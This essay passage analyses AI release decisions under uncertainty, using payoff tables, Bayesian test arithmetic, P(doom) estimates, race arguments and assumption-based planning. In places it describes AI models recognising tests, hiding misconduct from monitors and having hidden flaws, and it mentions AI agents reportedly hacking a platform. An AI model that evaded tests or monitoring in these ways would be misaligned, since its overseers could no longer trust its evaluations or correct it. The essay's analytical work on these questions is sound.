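In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. He considered the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. Wrongly accepting it would be much worse if the batch were given to children than if it were given to pet monkeys, and the hypothesis does not specify which use is planned. Jeffrey concluded that a scientist should report how probable the hypothesis is and leave others to combine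 that probability with how much harm a mistake would cause in whatever they plan to do. In the same way, one set of test results might justify letting an AI system sort email but not letting it run a power grid, and a safety team that just called the system "safe" would hide the difference.

Rudner anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so has still made a value judgement. His argument is not convincing as it stands, because a person can be 90% confident of something without having accepted any hypothesis about their own confidence. A slightly wrong probability also usually does less harm than wrongly declaring something safe. But if the break-even point is 99.4%, even the choice between reporting "99%" and "more than 99%" could affect the decision.

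Jeffrey's reply is harder to apply when no probability is available. He acknowledged that the most influential statisticians of his day thought there were often no reasonable grounds for assigning one. For such cases, Abraham Wald had proposed choosing the procedure whose greatest expected loss is smallest. Calculating those losses requires knowing how bad a mistake would be, so a scientist who used Wald's rule to choose between hypotheses would have to make the value judgements that Jeffrey wanted to leave to others. Jeffrey also called the rule "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism". Wald had shown that, under fairly weak conditions, the rule gives the same answer as expected value with the least favourable probabilities. In the release table, the least favourable probability for the transfer assumption is zero.

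Scientists can still report something less precise than a probability. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, recommends this for AI in a policy brief, on the grounds that ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk. Its example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. You know of one side with a star, so your Belief that the die will land on a star is 1/6. You know that two sides are blank, so up to four could have stars, and the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. In general,

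Plausibility of a claim = 1 − Belief that the claim is false.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility, here 3/6, is due to ignorance and would disappear if you saw the other three sides. CSET wants policymakers to ask experts how probable a risk is, and also how strong the evidence is that the harm will occur and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

A safety team could use the same method for the transfer assumption. If it gave 0.9 to evidence for the assumption and 0.001 to evidence against it, Belief would be 0.9 and Plausibility 0.999, which is the range considered above. The team could then partly keep Jeffrey's division of labour without a single probability, by reporting both numbers and leaving others to decide how to treat the gap. A reader who saw only "95%" could not tell whether it reflected a great deal of evidence or very little. But the team has to choose the numbers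 by judgement, because it has no procedure as easy as counting the sides of a die to establish that its evidence about an AI system deserves 0.9 and not 0.8. The harm a mistake could do is a good reason to choose them cautiously.

Value judgements also enter when experts turn their beliefs into advice. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2022) accepts the critics' objections to Rudner's original argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Anthropic, for example, had to decide where to set the boundary between "very low" and "low" risk, and that choice affects how alarmed readers will be.

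Who has to supply the evidence also matters. If the public must treat a product as safe until someone shows it is dangerous, its maker has a reason not to look for dangers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the argument that makers would gather more information if they had to show, to a set standard, that their product was safe. The standard need not be certainty; for the release table, it might be the 99.4% break-even point, if regulators could agree on the payoffs.

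### When the argument behind an estimate may be flawed

An extremely low estimate of catastrophic risk can make a decision look easier than it is, because the estimate itself may be wrong. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), for example, a physicist puts the chance that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a disastrous black hole at less than 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that a physicist has made a mistake is far greater.

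Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for taking such mistakes into account. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound. The estimate gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a million. There is a 1% chance that its argument is seriously flawed, and the risk would be 10% if it were. Then

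P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. Nearly all of this comes from the possibility of a flaw, so lowering the report's own estimate to one in a billion would make almost no difference.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. Even though dosing errors can kill patients, hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong.

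"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes between errors in theory, in the model and in calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was at fault when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity keeps it warm. The designers of Castle Bravo knew the relevant physics but left a reaction out of their model. Long arguments also give small errors more chances to occur. One safety analysis of an American accelerator concluded, in about 30 steps, that the risk of a disaster was less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument had about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. It was in fact flawed, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. The corrected estimate was still tiny, but the accelerator had been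 running for five years before anyone noticed the flaw.

If a risk estimate of one in a billion rests on flawed reasoning, the true risk is probably higher, because nearly every other possible value is higher. With an estimate of 40%, the true risk could just as easily be lower. Ord and colleagues argue that the formula would not forbid everything, even though nobody can be quite certain that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Where there is no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. In one of their examples, it raises an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. Someone who thought the paper's reasoning had a 90% chance of being wrong should still raise the estimate to about one in ten million.

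For the release decision, the break-even chance of failure is about 0.6%. If a developer's safety argument puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed and a 10% chance of failure if it is, as above, the overall risk is about 0.1% and expected value still favours release. But 1% seems too optimistic for an argument about a new kind of system that relies on assumptions nobody has been able to test. If the chance of a flaw were 10%, the overall risk would be about 1%, and the developer should hold back. The one-in-a-million estimate barely affects either decision.

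Deep uncertainty remains even with the formula. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what the risk would be if the collider's safety report were flawed, and the same is true of an AI developer's report. So the formula is more useful for showing that a very low estimate is unreliable than for producing a reliable one.

Independent arguments help more than a refined calculation. If two arguments each have an independent 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. The collider's safety report partly used this approach, arguing that any black holes would quickly decay, that stable ones would be unable to shed their electric charge, and that even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. Anthropic's eight claims about its models give less protection than eight independent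 claims would, because many of them would fail together if the models were good at hiding what they do.

### Estimates of AI doom

P(doom) usually means the probability that AI will destroy humanity. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) estimates it from four ways that humanity might survive. Scientists might be unable to build extremely powerful AI, or humanity might ban it. If people do build it, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Doom requires all four to fail, so the paper multiplies the probabilities that each fails given that the previous ones have failed. It counts near-extinction and a lasting loss of human autonomy as doom too, and considers the next few thousand years.

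| Chance that each way of surviving works | P(doom) |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 10% | 65.61% |

The range is very wide because multiplying four numbers compounds any disagreement about them. Even so, Cappelen and colleagues conclude from more moderate figures that the risk is substantial. They think 90% confidence in each survival story is unreasonable because every one faces serious obstacles.

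Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the method cannot deliver even this much. First, the ways of surviving depend on one another. Many methods of overseeing powerful AI would use AI, and would probably fail if nobody could align it. Allowing for this and a similar link with bans raises P(doom) in the middle row from 6.25% to about 10.4%. Second, the list may be incomplete. Adding a fifth category for survival stories that nobody has thought of, with a 50% chance, lowers the original 6.25% to 3.1%. If that category contains four separate stories with a 50% chance each, P(doom) falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is probably no sensible basis for giving P(doom) either a number or a range.

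The arithmetic does show that the 50% figures mean little. They reflect indifference between success and failure, and the answer changes by a factor of more than 25 depending on how people divide up the possibilities. But the conclusion about ranges goes too far. An overlooked way of surviving can only make doom less likely, so someone with good grounds for the original four figures could treat 6.25% as an upper limit without knowing how many survival stories were missing. Nobody has good grounds for those figures, but that has little to do with the fifth category.

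Grossi also makes a criticism that matters more for decisions, which is that trying to survive in one way can change the chance that other ways will work. Suppose an accident led people to cut off funding for AI research, but someone eventually built a powerful system anyway. Methods for controlling it might then be out of date, in which case the attempted ban would have made oversight less likely to work. A single figure for P(doom) averages over different actions people might take, so they cannot use it to choose among them.

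Cappelen and colleagues similarly suggest in a footnote that the probability of doom given a particular safety strategy may be more relevant to choosing a strategy than the overall probability. The same holds for a single release. Someone who puts P(doom) at 10% might favour releasing a particular model because it adds almost nothing to that risk, while someone who puts it at 1% might oppose a release that would account for most of it. To use the break-even formula, a developer needs the probability of disaster if it releases this system, rather than an overall P(doom).

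## What if caution can also lead to catastrophe?

In the release table, holding back never does worse than 0, which is right only if nothing terrible happens while the developer waits. The table needs a separate column for the case where the transfer assumption is true, so release would go well, but holding back lets a less careful rival go first and cause a catastrophe.

| | Assumption true, no rival disaster | Assumption false | Assumption true, rival disaster if held back |
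|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −10,000 | 100 |
| Hold back | 40 | 0 | −10,000 |

Maximin now ranks the acts equally, because each has a worst payoff of −10,000. Minimax regret now favors release over holding back, because the largest regret for holding back has risen from 60 to 10,100, while the largest regret for release is still 10,000.

Neither result should carry much weight. If the developer valued the rival's disaster at −9,800 instead of −10,000, both rules would again favour holding back, and nobody can estimate how bad a catastrophe would be to within 2%.

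Expected value is more informative. Let b be the probability that the assumption is false, c the probability of the rival disaster column, and a the probability of the remaining column. Holding back has the higher expected value when

b − c > (60a + 100c) / 10,000.

The right-hand side is never more than 1%, so the choice depends almost entirely on which catastrophic state is more likely. If b is 5% and c is 1%, the expected value of release is −405 and that of holding back is −62. If c rises to 6%, release stays at about −405 but holding back falls to −564.

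The probability c is easy to overestimate because it requires that the rival would go ahead, that its system would cause a disaster, and that this developer's release would have prevented it. If the first had a 90% chance, the second a 10% chance given the first, and the third a 10% chance given the first two, c would be only 0.9%. If the rival would cause a disaster whatever this developer did, both rows of the column would contain −10,000, so the column would not affect the choice.

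### Many gods, and a principle that forbids everything

Pascal's wager has a similar problem. Pascal compared believing in God with not believing, as if the only god who might exist were one who rewards belief. Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way. Critics have since suggested the possibility of a god who saves only sceptics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* describes one such god, a "perverse master" who punishes those who wager for him, much as caution causes the disaster in the new column.

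Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, thinks this objection goes too far. If heaven is infinitely good, any chance of it has infinite expected value, so the barest possibility of a god who favours sceptics seems to cancel the wager. Suppose an urn holds a million marbles, one white and the rest black. One lottery ticket wins if you draw a black marble, and another wins if you draw the white one. Anyone would prefer the first ticket, but if the prize is infinite, both have the same infinite expected value.

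Duncan therefore replaces infinity with an enormous finite number, H. Believing in the Christian god then beats not believing when

p(Christian god) − p(sceptics' god) > f / H,

where f stands for ordinary worldly gains and losses. As H grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and only the more probable god matters. The release inequality has the same form, with 10,000 in place of H.

Duncan then argues that nobody can tell which of the two gods is more probable. Christianity has scripture in its favour, but a god who rewarded people for respecting a lack of evidence would be less unjust than one who punished them for it. Both probabilities are well under 1%, and people cannot reliably compare such small numbers, so the wager cannot show which choice is better. An AI developer may be better placed, because it could have good reason to think that b is nearer 5% and c nearer 1%. If it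 thought both were about 5%, it would be in the same position as the person considering Pascal's wager.

Sunstein (2003) makes a related objection to precaution in general in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. The strong form of the precautionary principle requires regulating an activity even when nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. Sunstein calls this "literally paralyzing" because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Weaker versions apply only to serious or irreversible damage, but both catastrophes in the table would qualify.

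One reply is that there is better evidence for some dangers than for others. In *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, a workshop draft about climate change, Rendall (2017) considers the suggestion that cutting emissions could cause a worldwide depression, bring militarists to power and end in nuclear war. That could happen, but continued high emissions are much more likely to do permanent harm, and scientists understand how. Rendall thinks that for most activities, people have no more reason to fear acting than not acting. A precautionary rule can therefore cover only the few catastrophes with a credible cause. In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, Boyer-Kassem quotes a version of the principle that applies only where there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" for catastrophe.

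This restriction rules out far-fetched stories, but it doesn't settle the release decision, because both of the possible catastrophes are credible. A company's own release could end in disaster because models can recognise tests, and close competition means a rival could cause one if the company holds back. The evidence for the rival disaster is weaker in one respect, because nobody has shown that one company's release would prevent another company's disaster.

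### Does waiting cost more than it saves?

People also object to caution because delay postpones the benefits of technology. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated the loss from delaying the settlement of space. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each supported ten billion people, we would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay. If the stars powered computers that simulated human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

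Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed, even though these figures seem to favour haste. Delay loses only some of the potential lives, whereas extinction loses all of them. If settlement could last a billion years, starting 10 million years late would lose 1% of it, which is the same expected loss as adding one percentage point to the risk of extinction. On this view, almost any improvement in safety justifies the delay it requires.

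Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is much more favourable to speed, because it counts only the interests of people who already exist. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it now has a probability x of killing everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

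(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When people can wait while safety research lowers the risk, his basic model says to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk declines. For a risk that starts at 20%, the formula gives these results:

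| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1% |

A long wait is not worthwhile if safety research is very slow, because waiting gains little, or if it is very fast, because most of the work is soon done. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then study the system itself. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach that capability quickly and then be ready to pause before full deployment.

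In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. One reader attacked the arithmetic. Bostrom says in a footnote that x can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The simple model would then justify killing nearly 97% of people to give the rest 1,400 years each, which hardly anyone would accept. Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose interests dominated his earlier paper, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

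The model is a better argument against a permanent ban than against a short delay. About 170,000 people die every day, so about seven million die in six weeks, the length of Anthropic's delay in pretraining. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all deaths and the delay postponed it by the full six weeks. The delay would still, in expectation, save more existing people than would die because of it if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, since seven million is slightly less than 0.1% of the world's population.

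### Can safety work make the eventual failure worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, compare AI development to a climb to Armageddon. In their example, you are watching a rock climber who you are certain will fall. Four feet up, she asks you for chalk. The chalk will improve her grip and help her climb higher, but she will still fall. If you give it to her, she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

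The argument about AI has the same steps. A serious failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, will happen. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful, so people should not adopt them. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not later become more dangerous.

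Optimists reply that safety might improve quickly enough to prevent the failure. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety measures depend on fallible people and institutions, and that near-perfect safety requires a precision that destruction does not. Even if safety measures kept pace with the danger on average, they would sometimes fall behind. Others propose limiting the damage when a failure comes. Cappelen and colleagues respond that such measures have the same weaknesses and may also postpone failure.

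The argument can still hold if failure is not certain. Suppose an early failure would cause 100 units of harm and a later one 10,000. Safety work that postponed failure would reduce the expected harm only if it had a better than 99% chance of preventing the later failure.

The more doubtful assumption is that an early failure would prevent the later one. A fall from four feet ends the climb, but AI companies can carry on after an accident. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes companies trying to go even faster after hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If development continues after an early failure, withholding safety measures means people suffer both failures.

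Cappelen and colleagues consider a version of this objection. In their example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. You should obviously save it, even though the first successful attack will then be larger. They reply that the AI case is less certain because an early disaster, like the loss of the village, might lead people to protect themselves from later ones. But elsewhere in the paper they doubt that people could learn from AI failures quickly enough to prevent worse ones. Allowing an early failure achieves little unless people can learn that quickly, and if they can, optimism about safety looks more reasonable.

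Even if the argument succeeded, it would not be a reason to release a system. Chalk stands for safety work that lets companies keep building more powerful systems, while holding a system back is more like persuading the climber to stop. The paper mentions bans on some kinds of AI research as a possible implication.

### Must a careful developer stay in the race?

The most familiar argument from the rival disaster column is that safety-minded companies should keep building because, if they stop, others will build the same systems with less care. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, reports two versions of this argument in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). One is that China must not be the first to build AI that improves itself. In the other, each American company believes it must beat the rest because only it will use the technology morally.

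Bengio rejects both because he thinks neither country and none of the companies are prepared to build such AI safely. In terms of the table, b is high for everyone on this view, and a company reduces the danger by winning only if its own system is much less likely to cause a disaster than a rival's. If four companies each think they are the most careful, at least three of them are wrong. A company that stays in the race also pressures the others to hurry. Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in 2026, writes that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe.

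The argument can also weaken a company's commitments. *'They're playing with our lives'* (The Straits Times, 2026), an article on the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, reported that the company had removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. A company convinced that its absence would be a disaster cannot easily keep such a pledge. Coxon described colleagues as resigned to the race and trying only to make their own work as safe as possible.

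But Bostrom warns that a pause can backfire too, because it may move work to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance in a sudden leap afterwards. He is more favourable to a pause in which the leading company uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. That company can wait without letting anyone overtake it, so c stays low until a rival catches up, though he notes that any current lead is only a few months.

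Bengio advises employees of AI companies to leave, but a company that loses its most cautious staff might become less careful. He grants that employees have real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks safety efforts inside the companies are not slowing the race enough, because they sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He would like researchers to join organisations such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. The case for leaving is strongest for employees whose warnings do not change what their company releases, and weaker for those who can delay a release.

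Bengio also writes that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." A company choosing alone cannot follow this rule, because neither row of the three-column table meets it, which is the problem Sunstein identified. The rule makes more sense as a demand on all the companies together, because if every developer slowed down, no rival would go first.

### Two serious errors about machine minds

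There may also be no safe assumption about whether an AI system has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for their own sake. As with consciousness, there is no agreed test for moral status.

If people wrongly deny that a system can suffer, they might run millions of copies in misery and see no reason to stop. If they wrongly grant it moral status, they might spend resources on it that could have helped people or animals, or hesitate to shut down a dangerous system because it seemed like killing. Rules to protect its welfare could also hinder safety research. Anthropic, for example, tests its models by placing them in invented scenarios and altering their internal activations, which might be wrong to do to a being with its own interests.

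The stakes could be very large whether we delay or proceed. Bostrom's 2003 estimate of the lives lost to delay is about 10¹⁶ times larger if simulated minds count. A civilisation that replaced people with such minds might create an enormous amount of happiness, or it might contain nobody who experiences anything.

So neither assumption is a safe rule when we don't know whether a system is conscious. Worley's advice to minimise false positives doesn't settle which to assume, because it depends on what counts as a positive. A false positive could be treating a mindless system as conscious, if the positive finding is consciousness, or judging a harmful experiment harmless, if the positive finding is safety.

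But people do not have to make the same assumption for every purpose. When deciding whether to run a distressing experiment of little value, a researcher could accept, in Bratman's sense, that a system can suffer, without accepting that it has a right not to be shut down. Each decision would then depend on how bad the two errors would be in that case.

### When tiny probabilities decide everything

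Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if tiny probabilities of vast gains or losses determine every choice, as in Pascal's mugging. Bostrom's 2003 argument has this result for someone who simply maximises expected value. If the supercluster held 10²³ people at a time for a billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10³⁰ lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would then be worth 10¹⁰ lives, more than the number of people alive today.

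Many people find that conclusion absurd, but it is hard to avoid. Suppose you would always give up a tenth of your chance of a benefit to make the benefit ten times larger. If you started with a certain benefit, 200 such trades would leave you with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of a benefit 10²⁰⁰ times as large. To avoid this result, you have to refuse one of the trades, although each looks much like the one before.

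You could instead ignore all probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million. But then you would ignore a one-in-two-million risk every time it came up, and a million independent risks of that size add up to a 39% chance of disaster. Or you could cap how bad you consider any outcome to be, but then beyond some point further deaths would hardly matter.

Concern about AI need not be fanatical. The forum post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* rejects the comparison, and someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% is not relying on a tiny probability. But one person's effect on the outcome may still be tiny. A researcher whose career lowered the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save about eight existing people in expectation. Acting on such a small chance of making a difference is no stranger than voting in a large election, where the election is real and only the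 chance of casting the deciding vote is small. It is different from acting on a danger that almost certainly does not exist.

We can test whether the argument is fanatical by asking whether it would still support the same choice if the probability were one in a trillion. It would not with the original payoffs, but it would if the −10,000 became −10³⁰ to represent future lives. With that larger payoff, the reasoning would be fanatical even if the true risk were 5%.

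When both choices could lead to catastrophe, fanaticism does not reliably favour caution either. If both losses were 10³⁰, a gap between b and c of around one part in 10²⁸ would be enough to settle the choice. Nobody can estimate probabilities that finely, so a developer that followed the rule could reach a different decision just by rounding its numbers differently.

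## How can a decision be made to depend less on the assumption?

A developer can sometimes find a third option besides releasing a system or holding it back. Suppose the developer has kept its system away from electricity networks because a failure there could be permanent. It might instead let the system run the electricity supply of one small town that has a manual backup. The developer would gain less than from a full release, but people could repair the damage if the system failed.

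| | Transfer assumption true | Transfer assumption false |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −10,000 |
| Limited release | 70 | −50 |
| Hold back | 40 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the transfer assumption is true, limited release has an expected value of

70p − 50(1 − p) = 120p − 50.

Holding back has an expected value of 40p, so limited release is better when 80p > 50, that is, when p is above 62.5%. Full release has an expected value of 10,100p − 10,000, which is higher than that of limited release only when p is above about 99.7%. Limited release therefore has the highest expected value of the three when p is between 62.5% and about 99.7%.

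Two people who put p at 70% and 99% can therefore agree on a limited release without settling who is right. People who put it at 99% and 99.9% would still disagree, but the disagreement would matter less. At 99.9%, full release is worth about 90 units, limited release about 70 and holding back about 40, so the more confident person would give up about 20 units by accepting a limited release, compared with about 50 by holding back.

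Rules that use no probabilities give different answers about limited release. Minimax regret favours it, because its largest regret is 50, compared with 60 for holding back. Maximin still favours holding back, because its worst outcome is 0, compared with −50 for limited release. Limited release also does not help a company that would go bankrupt without a return of at least 20. For that company the assumption is still forced, unless it can find an option with a better worst case, perhaps by persuading an investor to cover its losses.

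### When is a limited release really reversible?

The −50 in the table is itself an assumption. Let q be the chance that an untrustworthy system does irreversible damage even in a limited release. The payoff when the transfer assumption is false is then

−50(1 − q) − 10,000q = −50 − 9,950q.

If p is 90%, limited release beats holding back only when q is below about 2.2%. If p is 99%, q can be as high as 29%. So the developer still relies on an assumption, but it is now mostly about the limits around the system, which engineers can partly test. For example, they can disconnect the system without warning and time how long the town takes to switch to its backup.

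To reverse a release, the developer has to notice the failure, stop the system and repair what it did, all before the damage becomes permanent. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot stop the model, because anyone may have kept a copy. Barrett and colleagues considered an invented company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' software. They raised three timing problems with the claim that someone could take the system down. Responding to a detected problem takes time, capabilities may grow during the period the claim covers, and the company may already have shipped products containing the agent's code, which switching off the agent would not remove.

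A small release can still be irreversible. A single user in a laboratory might do permanent harm with a system's help, while a million people could use the same system to sort their email without much danger. Developers also make mistakes about their own safeguards. Testers in 2026 thought some agents were isolated when those agents had internet access, and Viking 1's engineers broke the radio link they would have needed to correct their error. A release can also become harder to reverse over time, for example if the town saves money by dismissing the people who know how to run the backup.

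Good behaviour during a limited release is weaker evidence for the transfer assumption than it appears, because a system that behaves well only while people can correct it would also behave well in the town.

### How much do repeated tests help?

A developer can also try to raise p. Suppose it starts out 90% confident that its system is trustworthy, and has a test that catches 90% of untrustworthy systems and never fails a trustworthy one. Out of 1,000 such systems, all 900 trustworthy ones would pass, and so would 10 of the 100 untrustworthy ones. The developer's confidence after a pass should therefore be 900/910, or 98.9%, which is still below the 99.4% needed for full release to be better than holding back.

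A second, equally good, independent test would catch nine of the remaining ten. Confidence after two passes would be 900/901, or 99.9%, which is high enough for full release to beat limited release as well.

"Independent" here means that the second test is as likely to catch a system the first one missed as any other. If those ten systems passed because they recognised the test, and the second test is just as recognisable, all ten will pass again and confidence will stay at 98.9%. The second test has to catch at least 46% of the systems the first one missed to raise confidence above 99.4%, and about 73% to raise it above 99.7%.

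The developer has replaced part of the transfer assumption with an assumption that the two tests fail independently, which is easier to investigate. Researchers can train models with hidden flaws, run both tests on them, and, among the models that one test misses, count how many the other catches. A test of behaviour and an examination of internal activations probably share fewer weaknesses than two sets of conversations do. But planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones, so good results on planted flaws don't fully establish independence.

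A pass is also weaker evidence if the developer keeps adjusting the system until it passes. Suppose each adjustment leaves an untrustworthy system untrustworthy but gives it another 10% chance of passing. Within ten attempts, about 65% of untrustworthy systems would pass. A pass would then raise the developer's confidence only from 90% to about 93%.

### Assumption-based planning

Limited releases and independent tests help with an assumption that the developer has already noticed. To find assumptions that planners have missed, RAND researchers developed a method called assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. Army planners had been extrapolating trends into a single likely future. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) argued that a plan built on one future could go badly wrong in such uncertain times.

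Planners using the method list what an existing plan assumes, then pick out the load-bearing assumptions, those whose failure would force them to change the plan significantly. In one draft of Army doctrine, the researchers found 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated. One load-bearing assumption was that the Army's long-range weapons would work. The Army also assumed that it would fight alongside other countries' forces, but that assumption was not load-bearing because its operations would have been much the same if it had fought alone.

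Next, planners ask which of these assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event, even an unlikely one, could make them fail within the period the plan covers. Dewar and colleagues advise against shortening the list too early, and point out that the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe once seemed unlikely enough to leave out.

For each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable, planners prepare signposts, shaping actions, and hedging actions. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in how vulnerable the assumption is. A shaping action tries to influence whether the assumption holds, and a hedging action prepares for its failure. Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates these with a plan for a romantic dinner at a restaurant. The table adapts part of that example and applies the method to the release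 decision.

| | Dinner | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Load-bearing assumption | The car will get to the restaurant | Behaviour in tests carries over to irreversible situations |
| Why it is vulnerable | The car has been acting up | Models can recognise tests |
| Signpost | The car stalls the day before | Monitors find misconduct in ordinary use that tests missed |
| Shaping action | Have the car repaired | Make tests more like real use |
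| Hedging action | Ask to borrow a neighbour's car | Keep a manual backup and practise using it |

Signposts are the weakest part of the method when the assumption is about an AI system. Dewar and colleagues warn that a signpost must be genuine as well as clear, because an opponent may send false signals, as a bank robber does by waving an unloaded gun. If a model could hide its misconduct from monitors, the signpost would never change, and the developer might be reassured by that.

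Dewar and colleagues also offer a test of whether an action can wait. Planners can put it off if they expect enough warning before the assumption fails, or if they could still act quickly enough afterwards to do some good. Otherwise, they should consider acting now. A developer can often wait to fix a failure that only annoys customers. If the failure would be irreversible, acting afterwards is useless and a warning may never come, so the developer has to build and rehearse the backup before release.

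The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell used similar methods before it built an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. Its planners worried that the Soviet Union might open up to the West and sell Europe cheap gas. Their list of politicians who might lead such a change included Mikhail Gorbachev. To hedge, Shell cut the cost of the platform and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, Shell bought reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

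This is a single hand-picked success, so it is weak evidence of how often the method works. Dewar admits that it is hard to count the surprises a method has prevented. In late 2000 his team told a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume the economy would keep booming. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had fully done so.

The method is still useful against assumptions that nobody has noticed. Dewar suggests showing outsiders the list with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", which invites them to add what the planners missed. The designers of Castle Bravo might have benefited from writing down their assumption that lithium-7 would add nothing to the yield and showing it to someone willing to check it.

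### Testing options across many futures

The Army exercise explored four imagined worlds in detail. Robust decision making, a method RAND researchers developed around 2000, uses computers to examine thousands of possible futures. Analysts look for options that do reasonably well across a wide range of these futures, and for the conditions under which each option fails. They do not have to agree first on which future is most likely.

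*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes how Robalino and Lempert applied the method to climate policy. They built a model of how people choose energy technologies and set a plausible range for each uncertain quantity in it. There were far too many combinations of values to try, so they used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 representative ones. They then compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and a mixture of both, measuring each policy's regret under each of these combinations. The mixture could beat the tax alone when people's preferences varied and when either large-scale production brought big gains or people learned about new technology by adopting it. The last step in such a study is to search the remaining combinations for counterexamples, and to revise the policies or repeat the analysis if any turn up.

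Robust satisficing turns this approach into a decision rule. It favours the option that has a satisfactory result in the widest range of futures. Suppose a developer counts any payoff of −100 or better as satisfactory, and considers four futures:

| Future | Release | Limited release | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption true | 100 | 70 | 40 |
| Assumption false, limited release reversible | −10,000 | −50 | 0 |
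| Assumption false, limited release irreversible | −10,000 | −10,000 | 0 |
| Assumption true, rival disaster if held back | 100 | 70 | −10,000 |
| Satisfactory futures | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Limited release and holding back are tied, but an analyst could break the tie just by listing the same possibilities differently. Suppose the analyst split the irreversible future into two, one in which the system copies itself elsewhere and one in which its code is already in shipped products. Holding back would then be satisfactory in four futures out of five, and limited release in three. If the analyst instead split the rival disaster between two possible rivals, limited release would win by the same margin.

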